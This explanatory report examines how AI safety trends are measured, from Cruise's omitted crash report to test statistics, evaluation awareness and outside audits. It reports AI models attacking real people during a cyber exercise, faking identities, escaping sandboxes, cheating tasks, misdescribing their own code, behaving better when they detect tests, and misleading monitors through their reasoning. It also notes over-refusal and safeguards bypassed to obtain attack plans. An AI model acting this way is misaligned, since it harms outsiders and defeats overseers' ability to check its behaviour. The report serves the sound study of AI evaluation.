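Waymo's results don't apply to other companies. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, compared crashes per mile in San Francisco without correcting for unreported human crashes. Waymo's driverless cars had a lower rate than human ride-hail drivers, while Cruise's rate was far higher.

On October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing against a red light, knocking her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car ran over her and stopped. According to Local News Matters (2024), the car didn't detect her underneath and tried to pull over, dragging her more than 20 feet.

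Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA but left out the dragging. The car had recorded video. California's motor vehicle department said it learned about the dragging from another government agency, but Cruise disputed the department's account and said it had shown officials the full video.

California suspended Cruise's driverless license that month. Cruise's leaders left and the company laid off about a quarter of its staff (Fortune, 2024). In September 2024 NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million for incomplete reports (The Verge, *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report*, 2024). Two months later Cruise admitted to the U.S. Attorney's Office that it had submitted a false report to influence the investigation. It agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, which lets a company avoid trial if it meets certain terms.

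The two federal fines totaled $2 million, which is small compared with losing the California business. In Kaplow and Shavell's terms, the fines alone would have given a company little reason to report a failure that might lead to the loss of its license.

Cruise had reported the crash, so the omission would not have changed any crash statistics. But the false report left out what the car did after the first impact, which hid a serious software fault. An auditor who only compared the number of reports with that of police records would have found nothing wrong. To check what a report says, an auditor needs the original evidence, such as the car's video.

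### What chatbots and AI agents lack

Few failures of chatbots or AI agents have a witness with a separate record. A driver knows when a robotaxi has hit their car, but a person who follows a chatbot's bad medical advice may never connect it with their illness. Break-ins to computer systems by AI agents are more like car crashes, since the victim may have logs of the attack. Even so, the first two organizations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed its models' break-ins.

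AI companies also have no federal duty to report minor failures, whereas self-driving car companies must report light collisions. They have no common unit of exposure like the mile, either. Miles of city driving vary in difficulty, but far less than a request for a recipe differs from a conversation about suicide. Police records supply the human crash rate, but nobody has a national count of how often human advisers give dangerous answers or human programmers delete a customer's files.

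AI incidents also lack a clear sign of severity, like an airbag deployment, that doesn't depend on the company's judgment. The closest equivalents for agents may be events that other companies' systems record automatically, such as a bank reversing a payment or a cloud provider restoring a deleted database. A regulator could require those companies to keep such records and note when an AI agent was involved, then compare the records with the developer's reports.

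## Falling rates of dangerous behaviour in tests of AI models

When an AI developer says a new model is safer than its predecessor, it usually means that the model scored better on a set of tests. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that this is what the company means by such claims.

In a behavioral test, a grader, often another AI model, decides whether each run went wrong, and the rate is the share of runs that did. For example, in April 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported how often Anthropic's Claude models continued sabotage that was already under way. Mythos Preview did so in 7 percent of runs, Sonnet 4.6 in 4 percent, Opus 4.6 in 3 percent, and Opus 4.7 in none.

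### What a few dozen runs can show

A model can pass every run of a short test and still misbehave fairly often. If it goes wrong with probability *p* in each run, the chance of *n* clean runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 percent gives the highest rate that is still plausible after *n* clean runs:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

If a model shows no dangerous behaviour in 43 test runs, its true rate of dangerous behaviour could still be about 7 percent. The rate could be 1 percent after 300 such runs, and 0.6 percent after 500.

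Those limits assume that every run adds new information. Testers often repeat the same scenario several times, and a model may react the same way each time. In the worst case, running each of 100 scenarios five times provides no more information than running each once, so 500 runs without dangerous behaviour would rule out only rates above 3 percent.

Comparing two low rates takes even more runs. If a new model's true rate is 2 percent and its predecessor's was 4 percent, a tester needs about 1,100 runs of each model for an 80 percent chance of finding a significant difference. With a few hundred runs, a tester could not tell whether Sonnet 4.6's rate of 4 percent really differs from Opus 4.6's 3 percent.

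### Why a rate can fall

More runs reduce the error from chance, but they don't correct a misleading test. A measured rate can fall for at least four reasons that don't make the model any safer in use:

- **Evaluation awareness:** the model recognizes that it is in a test, whether or not it says so, and behaves better than it otherwise would.
- **Training on similar cases:** the developer trains the model on scenarios like those in the test, and the improvement doesn't carry over to other situations.
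- **A changed test or grader:** the new scenarios are less tempting, or the new grader is more lenient.
- **Less visible behavior:** the model misbehaves as often as before, but the grader sees fewer signs of it.

Any of these can occur alongside a real improvement, so evaluators usually have to work out how much of the fall each one explains.

### Mythos 5 and the models that followed it

In July 2026, AISI ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times across seven models. In 9 of its 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations outside the exercise, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI's investigation found no resulting real-world harm, according to its *Incident Report*.

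Nine runs in 43 is 21 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 11 to 35 percent. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took unsanctioned actions in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none, but they had only 44 runs in total, about nine each. A model that took no unsanctioned actions in nine runs could still have a true rate of 28 percent.

Even the interval for Mythos 5 is probably too narrow, because the runs were not independent. One agent left material online that later agents found and used. The conditions were also unusual, because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the developers' safeguards. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the exercise seem impossible to solve within the rules. The 21 percent therefore applies only to this exercise, and AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behavior is elsewhere.

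Anthropic did not foresee the incident from its own tests. Beforehand, it had described Mythos 5's behavior in tests as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8, an earlier model. Those tests had never included a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

After searching its own transcripts and finding separate break-ins, Anthropic built a simulated exercise of this kind, in which an AI auditor played the environment and tried to draw out bad behavior. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of 150 runs. The rate was 33 percent for its successor, Mythos 5.1, and 31 percent for Opus 5.

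That fall is far too large to be due to chance, but the trend depends on the starting model, much as the trend in toxic releases depends on the starting year. The newest models look slightly worse than the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which had rates of 21 and 22 percent, although the difference is close to what chance could produce. Anthropic is reluctant to rank its models precisely on this test because the results depend on how the auditor works.

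AISI built its own test with 100 simulated scenarios. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report how often eight models went as far as trying to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. They also examined the written reasoning to see why the models sometimes held back. The eight included Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released without AISI testing.

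| Model | Developer | Runs | Attempted attacks | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
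| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two zeros in the table mean different things. Opus 5.5 mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or outside its task, while GPT-5.5 mostly wrote that an attack would run into practical problems. A more capable model with GPT-5.5's inclinations might have gone ahead. OpenAI's later models did attack more often, as AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) had found in September. The figure for Opus 4.8 may also be too low, because it ran out of room for further text in 153 of its 200 runs.

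Mythos 5.1 misbehaved in 33 percent of runs in Anthropic's test and 0.3 percent in AISI's. Much of this gap may come from different definitions of misbehaviour. Anthropic counted any of several severe actions, such as faking an identity, while AISI's figure covers only the last stage of an attack. From Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1, the rate fell by 60 percent in Anthropic's test and by more than 99 percent in AISI's.

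Both tests also recreate situations in which Mythos 5 was already known to have failed. This favors any other model, just as OpenAI could make a new model look better by testing it on conversations the old one got wrong. But Mythos 5.1 did better in coding tasks unrelated to cybersecurity too, where Anthropic measured how often models tried to escape a restricted environment. Mythos 5 tried in 59 percent of runs, Opus 5 in 15 percent and Mythos 5.1 in none.

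### Better training or better recognition

Anthropic suspects that changes in training explain part of the improvement. Its main evidence concerns biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the facts in whatever way lets it continue with its task. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the worst, Opus 5's average score fell from about 4.4 early in one stage of training to 1.7 late in that stage. In a separate experiment, adding more training scenarios about good conduct also lowered the score.

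The improvement is more credible because Anthropic had not been tracking biased reasoning closely before the incidents, so it is unlikely to have trained the models to do well on this measure. However, the company found no single cause, and a model could also become better at recognizing tests during the same training. Anthropic's October analysis of the AISI incident again suggested that better training may have contributed, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

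AISI gives more weight to evaluation awareness. In its 100 scenarios, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test, meaning a test of whether it behaves as intended, in only 2 percent of runs. The newer Anthropic models did this much more often. AISI also simulated the July incident, and Opus 5.5 was the only model that never continued the attack. After reading the transcripts, Järviniemi and colleagues thought that Opus 5.5's improvement over earlier Anthropic models might be partly due to awareness of being tested. They say they can't confidently attribute the improvement to training, though they don't deny that it helped.

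A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated can look more dangerous than it is, because it may attack in the belief that nobody can get hurt. In 89 percent of AISI's runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote that its tools were returning fabricated results, so its 32 percent rate may overstate what it would do on the real internet. In every run of Anthropic's replication that included a severely harmful action, the model treated at least part of the situation as fake.

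Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating such attacks as important evidence of a problem. In July, Mythos 5 had also said its targets were simulated, although they were real people. A tester who excused every attack by a model that claimed to be in a simulation would have excused that incident too.

### When more runs are aware

If some runs are aware and others are not, the overall rate is a weighted average:

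overall rate = *a* × *p*ₐ + (1 − *a*) × *p*ᵤ

Here *a* is the share of runs in which the model recognizes the test, *p*ₐ is the rate of misbehavior in those runs, and *p*ᵤ is the rate in the others. Suppose the model misbehaves in 5 percent of the runs in which it recognizes the test and in 60 percent of the others.

| | Aware share | Contribution of aware runs | Contribution of unaware runs | Overall rate |
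|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | 1% | 48% | 49% |
| New model | 70% | 3.5% | 18% | 21.5% |

The measured rate of dangerous behaviour falls by more than half, although the two models behave the same as each other both when they detect a test and when they don't. If real use never looks like a test, both models behave dangerously 60 percent of the time there.

The same formula gives the increase in awareness that would be needed to explain an observed fall by itself. In the most extreme case, aware runs never go wrong and unaware runs go wrong as often as Mythos 5 did. The newer model in Anthropic's test would then have to be aware in about 60 percent of runs to explain the fall from 82 to 33 percent. AISI's result is harder to explain this way, because Opus 5.5 would have to be aware in at least 98 percent of runs, even if its true rate were 1 percent, the highest that is plausible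 after 300 clean runs.

That makes awareness less likely to explain the whole fall in AISI's test, but it doesn't rule it out, because nobody can directly measure the share of runs in which a model is aware of being tested. When AISI asked Mythos 5 afterward what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45 percent of the time, though it had raised the idea unprompted in only 2 percent of runs. The question may have suggested the idea, or the model may have recognized some tests without mentioning it.

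Anthropic's replication offers some evidence that behaviour improved for reasons other than models' awareness of being tested. The two newer models, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5, concluded less often than Mythos 5 that the exercise was simulated. Even when they did conclude this, they caused severe harm less often than Mythos 5 did when it reached the same conclusion. This second difference is what better training would produce, although measuring it relies on what the models wrote about their beliefs.

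### Why aware and unaware runs are hard to compare

Comparing the runs in which a model mentions a test with the runs in which it doesn't may not isolate the effect of awareness, because awareness wasn't assigned at random. A crude scenario may both look like a test and make the right choice obvious, so a model will often be aware and well behaved in the same runs even if neither causes the other.

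Suppose a test has 100 runs of crude scenarios and 100 of subtle ones. The model behaves dangerously in 10 percent of the crude runs and 50 percent of the subtle ones, whether or not it suspects a test. It suspects a test in 80 of the crude runs and 20 of the subtle ones.

| | Crude runs | Subtle runs | Runs that go wrong | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aware | 80 | 20 | 8 + 10 | 18% |
| Unaware | 20 | 80 | 2 + 40 | 42% |

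Awareness has no effect in this example, even though it appears to reduce misbehavior by more than half. The same comparison can also make a real effect look too small. A model may start to suspect a test only because it has noticed a tempting chance to misbehave, so the aware runs would include more of the hardest cases.

A better method is to change the cue and keep everything else the same. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, did this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about rules against covert behavior, such as secretly breaking instructions or deliberately doing badly on a test. Its rate of covert actions across 26 kinds of test fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent.

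To find out whether awareness had contributed, the researchers edited the models' written reasoning to add or remove statements about being tested for alignment, then let the models continue. The models took covert actions less often when they were aware of the test and more often when they were unaware. The researchers therefore couldn't rule out that awareness had produced part of the thirtyfold fall.

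Later work shows that the effect varies between models and depends on how a model interprets the test's purpose. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks in tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in tests, the opposite of what most discussions of evaluation awareness assume. The gap was largest for the models that most often wrote down a mistaken idea of what the test was measuring.

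Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the model. Telling it only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's correct aim or an incorrect one changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions. This fits the earlier study, which looked specifically at awareness of being tested for alignment. A model may push past a warning if it expects a test of persistence, but stop if it expects a test of caution.

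In November 2026, the pseudonymous researcher peralice added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, describing the task as part of a benchmark that "measures agent behaviour" (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, 2026). Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 are the general-release counterparts of Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2.

| | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
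| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |
| Fall between models | 40% | 87% |

A tester who used only the version with the added line would have concluded that Anthropic had nearly eliminated the cheating. The version without it suggests a real but much smaller improvement. Even that improvement may be overstated, since Fable 5.2 might have recognized without help that the task was a trap. The result comes from a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

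### Training on cases like the test

If a developer trains its models on the same scenarios it uses to test them, it can no longer tell whether they have learned to behave well or only learned those scenarios. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic compared several kinds of training on older Claude models. Training a model on cases like those in one test improved its score on that test, but not its results in separate audits.

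Less direct training worked better. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehavior in a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and on stories about AI systems that behave well, also helped. A large improvement on one test is therefore more convincing when the training was very different from the test and other tests improved too.

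Future results on the July scenarios will be harder to interpret. Anthropic has made its simulated version of the exercise a standard part of its testing before release. That is sensible, since the old tests missed the problem, but Anthropic will now see every model's score and will want to lower a bad one. A fall in the next few models' scores could come from a general improvement or from training on cases that resemble the exercise.

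### Misbehavior that becomes harder to see

Graders often rely on the reasoning a model writes while it works. Suppose a model takes forbidden shortcuts in 30 percent of runs and mentions them in its reasoning in two-thirds of those runs. A grader that relies on this reasoning records a rate of 20 percent. If later training leads the model to mention the shortcuts in only a third of those runs, the recorded rate falls to 10 percent, although the model takes shortcuts as often as before. In the four-factor formula, *d*, the chance that someone notices an event, has halved.

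A model's reasoning can also mislead a grader. When one of Anthropic's monitors read the transcript of Mythos 5 uploading malicious software, it flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions. After Anthropic removed the reasoning, leaving the instructions, the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50 percent of the same actions.

People can also make the mistake of believing a model's description of its own work. On a benchmark that peralice was helping to develop, Fable 5.2 appeared to cheat at an average rate of about 10 percent, compared with about 30 percent for the next best model. In some of the runs that the graders had marked as cheating, the model described an innocent solution that didn't match its code. These runs looked like false alarms until closer inspection. If peralice had believed the descriptions and overruled the graders, the measured rate would have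 been even lower.

Asking a model questions instead of observing its actions can hide dangerous behaviour. When AISI replayed the July incident, it added up to 16 clarifications indicating that the target was a real person unconnected with the exercise. As clarifications were added, Mythos 5 more often answered correctly when asked whether an attack would cause harm, but with all 16 it still continued the attack in every run. A test that only asked Mythos 5 what was right would have shown a large improvement even though its behaviour had barely changed. After AISI added an explicit instruction not to attack, the model still continued the attack in 3 of 25 runs.

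If the grader has changed, the developer can keep the old transcripts and grade them again with the new grader, as it would if the definition of an incident had changed. It can also have people check a random sample of the runs the new grader cleared. If the scenarios have changed, the developer can run the old model on the new ones, provided it still has the old model.

### Held-out tests

A held-out test is one the developer never uses to train a model or choose between its versions. It is the best protection against training on similar cases, and it works best when an outsider keeps the scenarios secret. Keeping them secret has become harder as models have gained access to the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which a model recognized a public test of web research and decrypted the test's answers.

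Published descriptions of tests can also end up in the text that developers use to train new models. Cam (2026), in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, proposes that developers filter out details of specific tests, training environments and oversight methods. Cam says the case for this rests heavily on intuition and conceptual arguments so far. Filtering out everything relevant would also be difficult, since a model could infer a lot about its tests from general knowledge of how people test software.

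Keeping a test secret doesn't prevent models from recognising it as a test. AISI had only just built its 100 scenarios, but several models still identified them as possible tests. So even if a held-out test shows that an improvement extends to unfamiliar cases, the improvement may not persist when models aren't being tested.

### Scenarios built from real traffic

Testers can make a scenario more realistic by starting from a record of real use and letting the new model take over partway through, so that the files, the user's requests and the earlier mistakes are all real. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes how researchers measured realism by how easily test transcripts can be distinguished from real interactions, and tried to increase it by giving the AI auditor resources from real deployments.

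Even in a perfectly realistic test, models would sometimes suspect a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues note that OpenAI found signs that a model thought it was in a simulation in 0.76 percent of its real internal traffic. That figure is a useful target for tests. If models suspect a simulation in about 1 percent of test runs, the test may be about as convincing as real work, whereas a rate of 40 percent would mean that something in the test reveals that it isn't real.

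The main weakness of testing with real traffic is that dangerous situations are rare. If a model does something harmful in one task out of 100,000, a tester has to replay about 300,000 tasks to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. Testers can add a temptation to an ordinary record, but the addition may be what lets the model detect the test. Privacy rules may also prevent outsiders from seeing the records, and old records don't cover new uses of AI.

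When a behavior is common enough to measure in real use, a developer can compare its rate there with its rate in tests. OpenAI has begun to track the gap that Hsu and Arnesen found between the two rates. If the gap changes from one model to the next, test results alone will give the wrong trend for real use. OpenAI produces both figures, so the comparison is not an outside check.

### Suppressing awareness inside the model

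Researchers with access to a model's internal workings can look for patterns of activity that appear when the model recognizes a test, and weaken them while it runs. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 and found that misbehaviour increased in some tests. Because the tester decides which runs get the treatment, differences between crude and subtle scenarios don't distort the comparison.

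The pattern that accompanies "this is a test" may overlap with the one that accompanies "this looks suspicious", so weakening it could make the model less cautious about real dangers too. The intervention may also make the model work worse in general. Testers can check for this by making an equally strong change to an unrelated pattern and seeing whether misbehavior rises by as much. If they have found only some of the patterns involved, the model may still recognize the test, and they would then underestimate how much this awareness affects its behavior.

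### Reporting the measured effect

Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, reports how often the model's awareness of being tested affected its behavior in audits. Anthropic used interpretability tools to examine the model's internal activity in each transcript, and an AI judge scored the evidence. The judge found that this awareness had affected a specific choice in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5.

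*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, credits Anthropic with measuring evaluation awareness but objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of its effect. The system card reports that awareness shaped a choice in 43 percent of transcripts, but not whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much. The post also says the system card is confusingly worded about how common awareness was.

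The criticism is fair, although the published percentages allow a rough calculation. Suppose awareness prevented all misbehavior in the 43 percent of transcripts where it appeared, and the other 57 percent were typical of how the model behaves when it suspects nothing. The rate without awareness would then be about 1.75 times the measured rate (1 divided by 0.57). For Opus 5.5, the same calculation gives about 1.56 times the measured rate.

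On those assumptions, the increase in evaluation awareness between the two models would lower the measured rate by only 11 percent. If misbehavior had fallen by half, most of the fall would need another explanation. But the calculation fails if the tools missed many runs in which the model was aware of the test, or if those runs contained the strongest temptations. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

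Direct measurement would be much better than this kind of estimate. For each test behind a claim of improved safety, a developer could run the old and new models with and without an added cue, and again with awareness suppressed, and publish all the rates with the number of runs and scenarios. If the improvement is about the same under every condition, awareness probably explains little of it. If the improvement is much larger with the cue, part of it comes from the model's ability to recognize a test. In peralice's small experiment, the improvement was 23 percentage points without the cue and 46 with it.

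## Independent tests and audits of AI developers

A developer that publishes all its test results, with and without cues, is still assessing its own work. Outsiders check some of that work, and what they can establish depends mostly on what they have access to.

| Type of check | What the outsider sees | Who can prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Covert testing | The public product, as any customer gets it | Nobody, though the developer can suspend the tester's account |
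| Cooperative testing | A model before release, or with some safeguards turned off | The developer, and sometimes a government |
| Review of a risk report | The developer's own account of its evidence | The developer |
| Audit of internal records | Logs, test transcripts and staff | The developer, unless a law requires the audit |

### A covert test of four chatbots

In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates on behalf of the US Congress, tested whether popular chatbots would help someone plan an attack. It chose the four most used (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok) and randomly assigned each to one scenario, either a bombing or an attack on the electrical grid, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026).

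All four chatbots produced feasible plans in under 12 hours, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*. GAO used research, surveillance and interviews with experts to confirm that the plans were feasible. The information wasn't new, but turning it into plans would otherwise have taken weeks or months.

In every case, the chatbots refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts, but GAO got around these safeguards with common techniques. A developer that measured safety by the number of requests it blocked could have counted these sessions as successes.

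All four attempts to get past the safeguards succeeded, which shows that the safeguards could fail but not how often. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of four successes is *p*⁴, which is above 5 percent whenever *p* is above about 0.47. Similar attempts might therefore fail about half the time.

The sample is also too small to show most changes over time. If GAO repeated the exercise next year and succeeded with only one chatbot instead of four, the difference could easily be chance (*p* = 0.14 in Fisher's exact test, which suits very small samples). Only a drop to zero would be statistically significant.

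A yes-or-no result can also miss a real improvement. If testers needed ten hours to get the plans in 2026 and 60 hours in 2027, the safeguards would have become much harder to bypass, but the score would still be four out of four. GAO notes that the time depends on the topic and the user's experience, so a useful series of tests would need equally skilled testers who follow the same procedure each year. It would also need to identify the chatbots, which GAO's public summary labels only as Platforms A to D.

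Larger covert tests are possible. In March 2026 the Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and CNN published a test of ten chatbots in which testers posed as 13-year-olds. Eight of the ten chatbots helped to plan violence, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*. The test covered more than 700 responses, or about 70 per chatbot if each gave the same number. If a chatbot had helped in half of its 70 responses, a second test of the same size would have about an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop in that rate to 27 percent.

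Covert tests resemble the unannounced back-checks in Gujarat because the developer can't prepare for them. But they don't cover models that a company uses only internally, and they don't measure how often real users ask for such help.

### Testing with the developer's help

In summer 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, and they published the results in August. Both companies turned off some safeguards for the tests. The models had already been released to the public when they were tested.

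Anthropic's *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own models, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated more readily with misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models refused up to 70 percent of the questions in a test of factual accuracy. OpenAI's reasoning models refused far less often but gave more wrong answers.

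The second result shows that a trend can depend on the measure used. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 20 wrong. Its successor refuses 70 of the same questions and gets 9 of the other 30 wrong. The number of wrong answers has fallen by 55 percent, but the share of answers that are wrong has risen from 20 to 30 percent.

A rival AI developer is a useful tester because it has its own test scenarios, which the model's developer is less likely to have trained on, and no incentive to overstate a competitor's safety. But it may be biased toward finding faults, and it may know how to get the best performance from its own models but not from the competitor's. One round of tests also can't show whether safety is improving, so the companies would have to repeat the same tests on later models.

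Government testers have had deeper access. In September 2025 Anthropic said that it had given them models at several stages of development, along with early safeguards and internal security information, and that it had changed its defenses in response to their findings. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) describes this access and explains that without it, government testers can still find problems after a release, but too late for the developer to fix them before launch.

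Giving testers early access to models is good for safety but makes results harder to compare from year to year. If AISI tests an unfinished version one year and a finished one the next, the second will probably look safer even if the released models are equally safe. Testers should therefore also evaluate the final version every time.

### Mythos 5.1 and the missing test

On September 1, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without first submitting it to AISI, although it had given access to similar US organizations. This was the first time the company had left AISI out, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026). That week, AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

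Anthropic gave no public reason for leaving AISI out. In its launch post, quoted in Jones (2026), *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, Anthropic said that only US organizations could use the model for now and that it was working with the US government to widen access. This does not fully explain the omission because, as Ticong points out, Anthropic had also restricted Mythos 5 to selected US organizations but still let AISI test it.

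Government policy may have played a part. Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure first, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). If the policy did apply to every new frontier model, it could explain the treatment of Mythos 5.1, but it would make AISI's early test of Astra harder to explain, unless US officials had already finished testing Astra.

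In October the Trump administration reversed the request, according to a Telegraph report described in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

Nothing in the episode suggests that Anthropic was hiding a bad result, and Mythos 5.1 later did well in AISI's simulated scenarios. Outsiders could also have tested Fable 5.1, which has the same underlying model, from the day it launched. But its safeguards block some of the cybersecurity work in which Mythos 5 misbehaved.

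### How the choice of models can bias a trend

A series of sound tests can still give a false trend if the tested models aren't typical. The size of the error is:

average rate of tested models − average rate of all models = Cov(*s*, *p*) / *s̄*

For each model, *p* is its true rate of misbehavior, and *s* is 1 if it is tested and 0 if not. The share of models tested is *s̄*. The covariance Cov(*s*, *p*) is negative when models that misbehave more often are less likely to be tested, and zero when testing is unrelated to the rate of misbehavior.

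Suppose a developer releases four models in a year, whose true rates of unsafe behavior are 2, 4, 8 and 10 percent. An outside tester examines all four and reports an average of 6 percent. The next year's four models have the same rates, but the tester receives only the two safest. The reported average falls to 3 percent, even though the tester has made no mistakes and the developer's models are no safer.

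A government could cause the same bias unintentionally by holding back the most capable models for its own review, because a model that is better at hacking is also better able to carry out an attack.

Assessment results can also be filtered before publication. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use confidential information. If a developer can veto publication, the results it withholds are likely to be the embarrassing ones.

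An analyst can show how much missing models could change a result by calculating the best and worst cases, as Bennear did for plants that stopped reporting. Suppose a tester examines four of a year's five models and finds that they misbehave 2 percent of the time on average. The average for all five would be 1.6 percent if the fifth model never misbehaves, and 13.6 percent if it misbehaves 60 percent of the time, as Mythos 5 did in AISI's scenarios. One missing model can therefore affect the average more than all the others combined. Testers should list every model a developer released, including those they didn't test, and test the missing ones later where they can.

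### METR's reviews of Anthropic

A reviewer of a risk report starts from the developer's own argument. In 2025 METR reviewed a pilot report in which Anthropic assessed the risk that its models would sabotage people's work or oversight. Anthropic judged the risk very low but not negligible. METR agreed with the overall conclusion but disputed parts of the reasoning.

Such a review can expose a weak inference, but it can't easily reveal an event that the developer missed. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 attributes this change to greater uncertainty after the incidents in cybersecurity tests. People found those incidents by searching transcripts, and even a careful reading of an earlier risk report would not have uncovered them.

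The system card also says that METR tested the model and that METR's findings were consistent with Anthropic's view that the risk from automated AI research was low. This is useful, but it is Anthropic's one-sentence summary of METR's work. An independent report from METR would show readers what it tested and any points where it disagreed. Anthropic's August risk report also includes a review of the company's risk assessment by Claude, but this is not an outside opinion because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

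METR's investigation of Anthropic's break-ins is closer to an audit, because METR has access to staff and transcripts. But an investigation that starts from known cases is better suited to explaining why they happened than to estimating how often similar ones occur. METR would need a random sample of all relevant runs to estimate that.

### What different levels of audit can establish

Brundage and colleagues propose that outside auditors verify developers' safety claims using deep, secure access to confidential information. They divide audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) according to how much confidence an audit justifies.

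| Level | What the audit involves | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly assesses particular systems, and relies heavily on information from the company | Yes, this is the best of current practice |
| AAL-2 | Uses more confidential information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Takes fewer of the company's assumptions on trust | No |
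| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | No |

People who work at organizations that assess AI companies, including METR and Apollo Research, helped write the proposal, and they have a professional interest in more auditing. The proposal nevertheless describes the two highest levels of auditing as beyond anyone's present ability.

If a developer claimed that incidents fell by 40 percent, an auditor at AAL-1 could rerun some safety tests but would mostly have to trust the incident log. At AAL-2, the auditor could compare the log with other internal records and interview the staff who classified the cases. Neither audit could rule out a determined effort to hide incidents.

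An AAL-2 audit would still be useful. Many of the false declines in pollution and injury figures came from thresholds, changed definitions and uncounted sources. An auditor with good access could find all of these without having to uncover coordinated deception.

If a developer keeps its old models available, an independent tester can already run the old and new models on the same secret scenarios and calculate the change in test results without using any of the developer's figures. The result applies only to those scenarios, and it can still be distorted if the models recognize that they are being tested.

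### Who chooses and pays the auditor

From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year. It is the first US state to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

In Gujarat, requiring audits achieved little by itself. Audit reports became much more accurate only after a reform changed who chose, paid and checked the auditors.

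| | Gujarat after the reform | METR's reviews of Anthropic | The *Frontier AI Auditing* proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | Researchers, at random | Anthropic and METR, by agreement | Standard terms would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor |
| Who pays | A central fund, at a fixed rate | METR says it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations | Auditors would disclose financial ties, and others would look for new ways to pay them |
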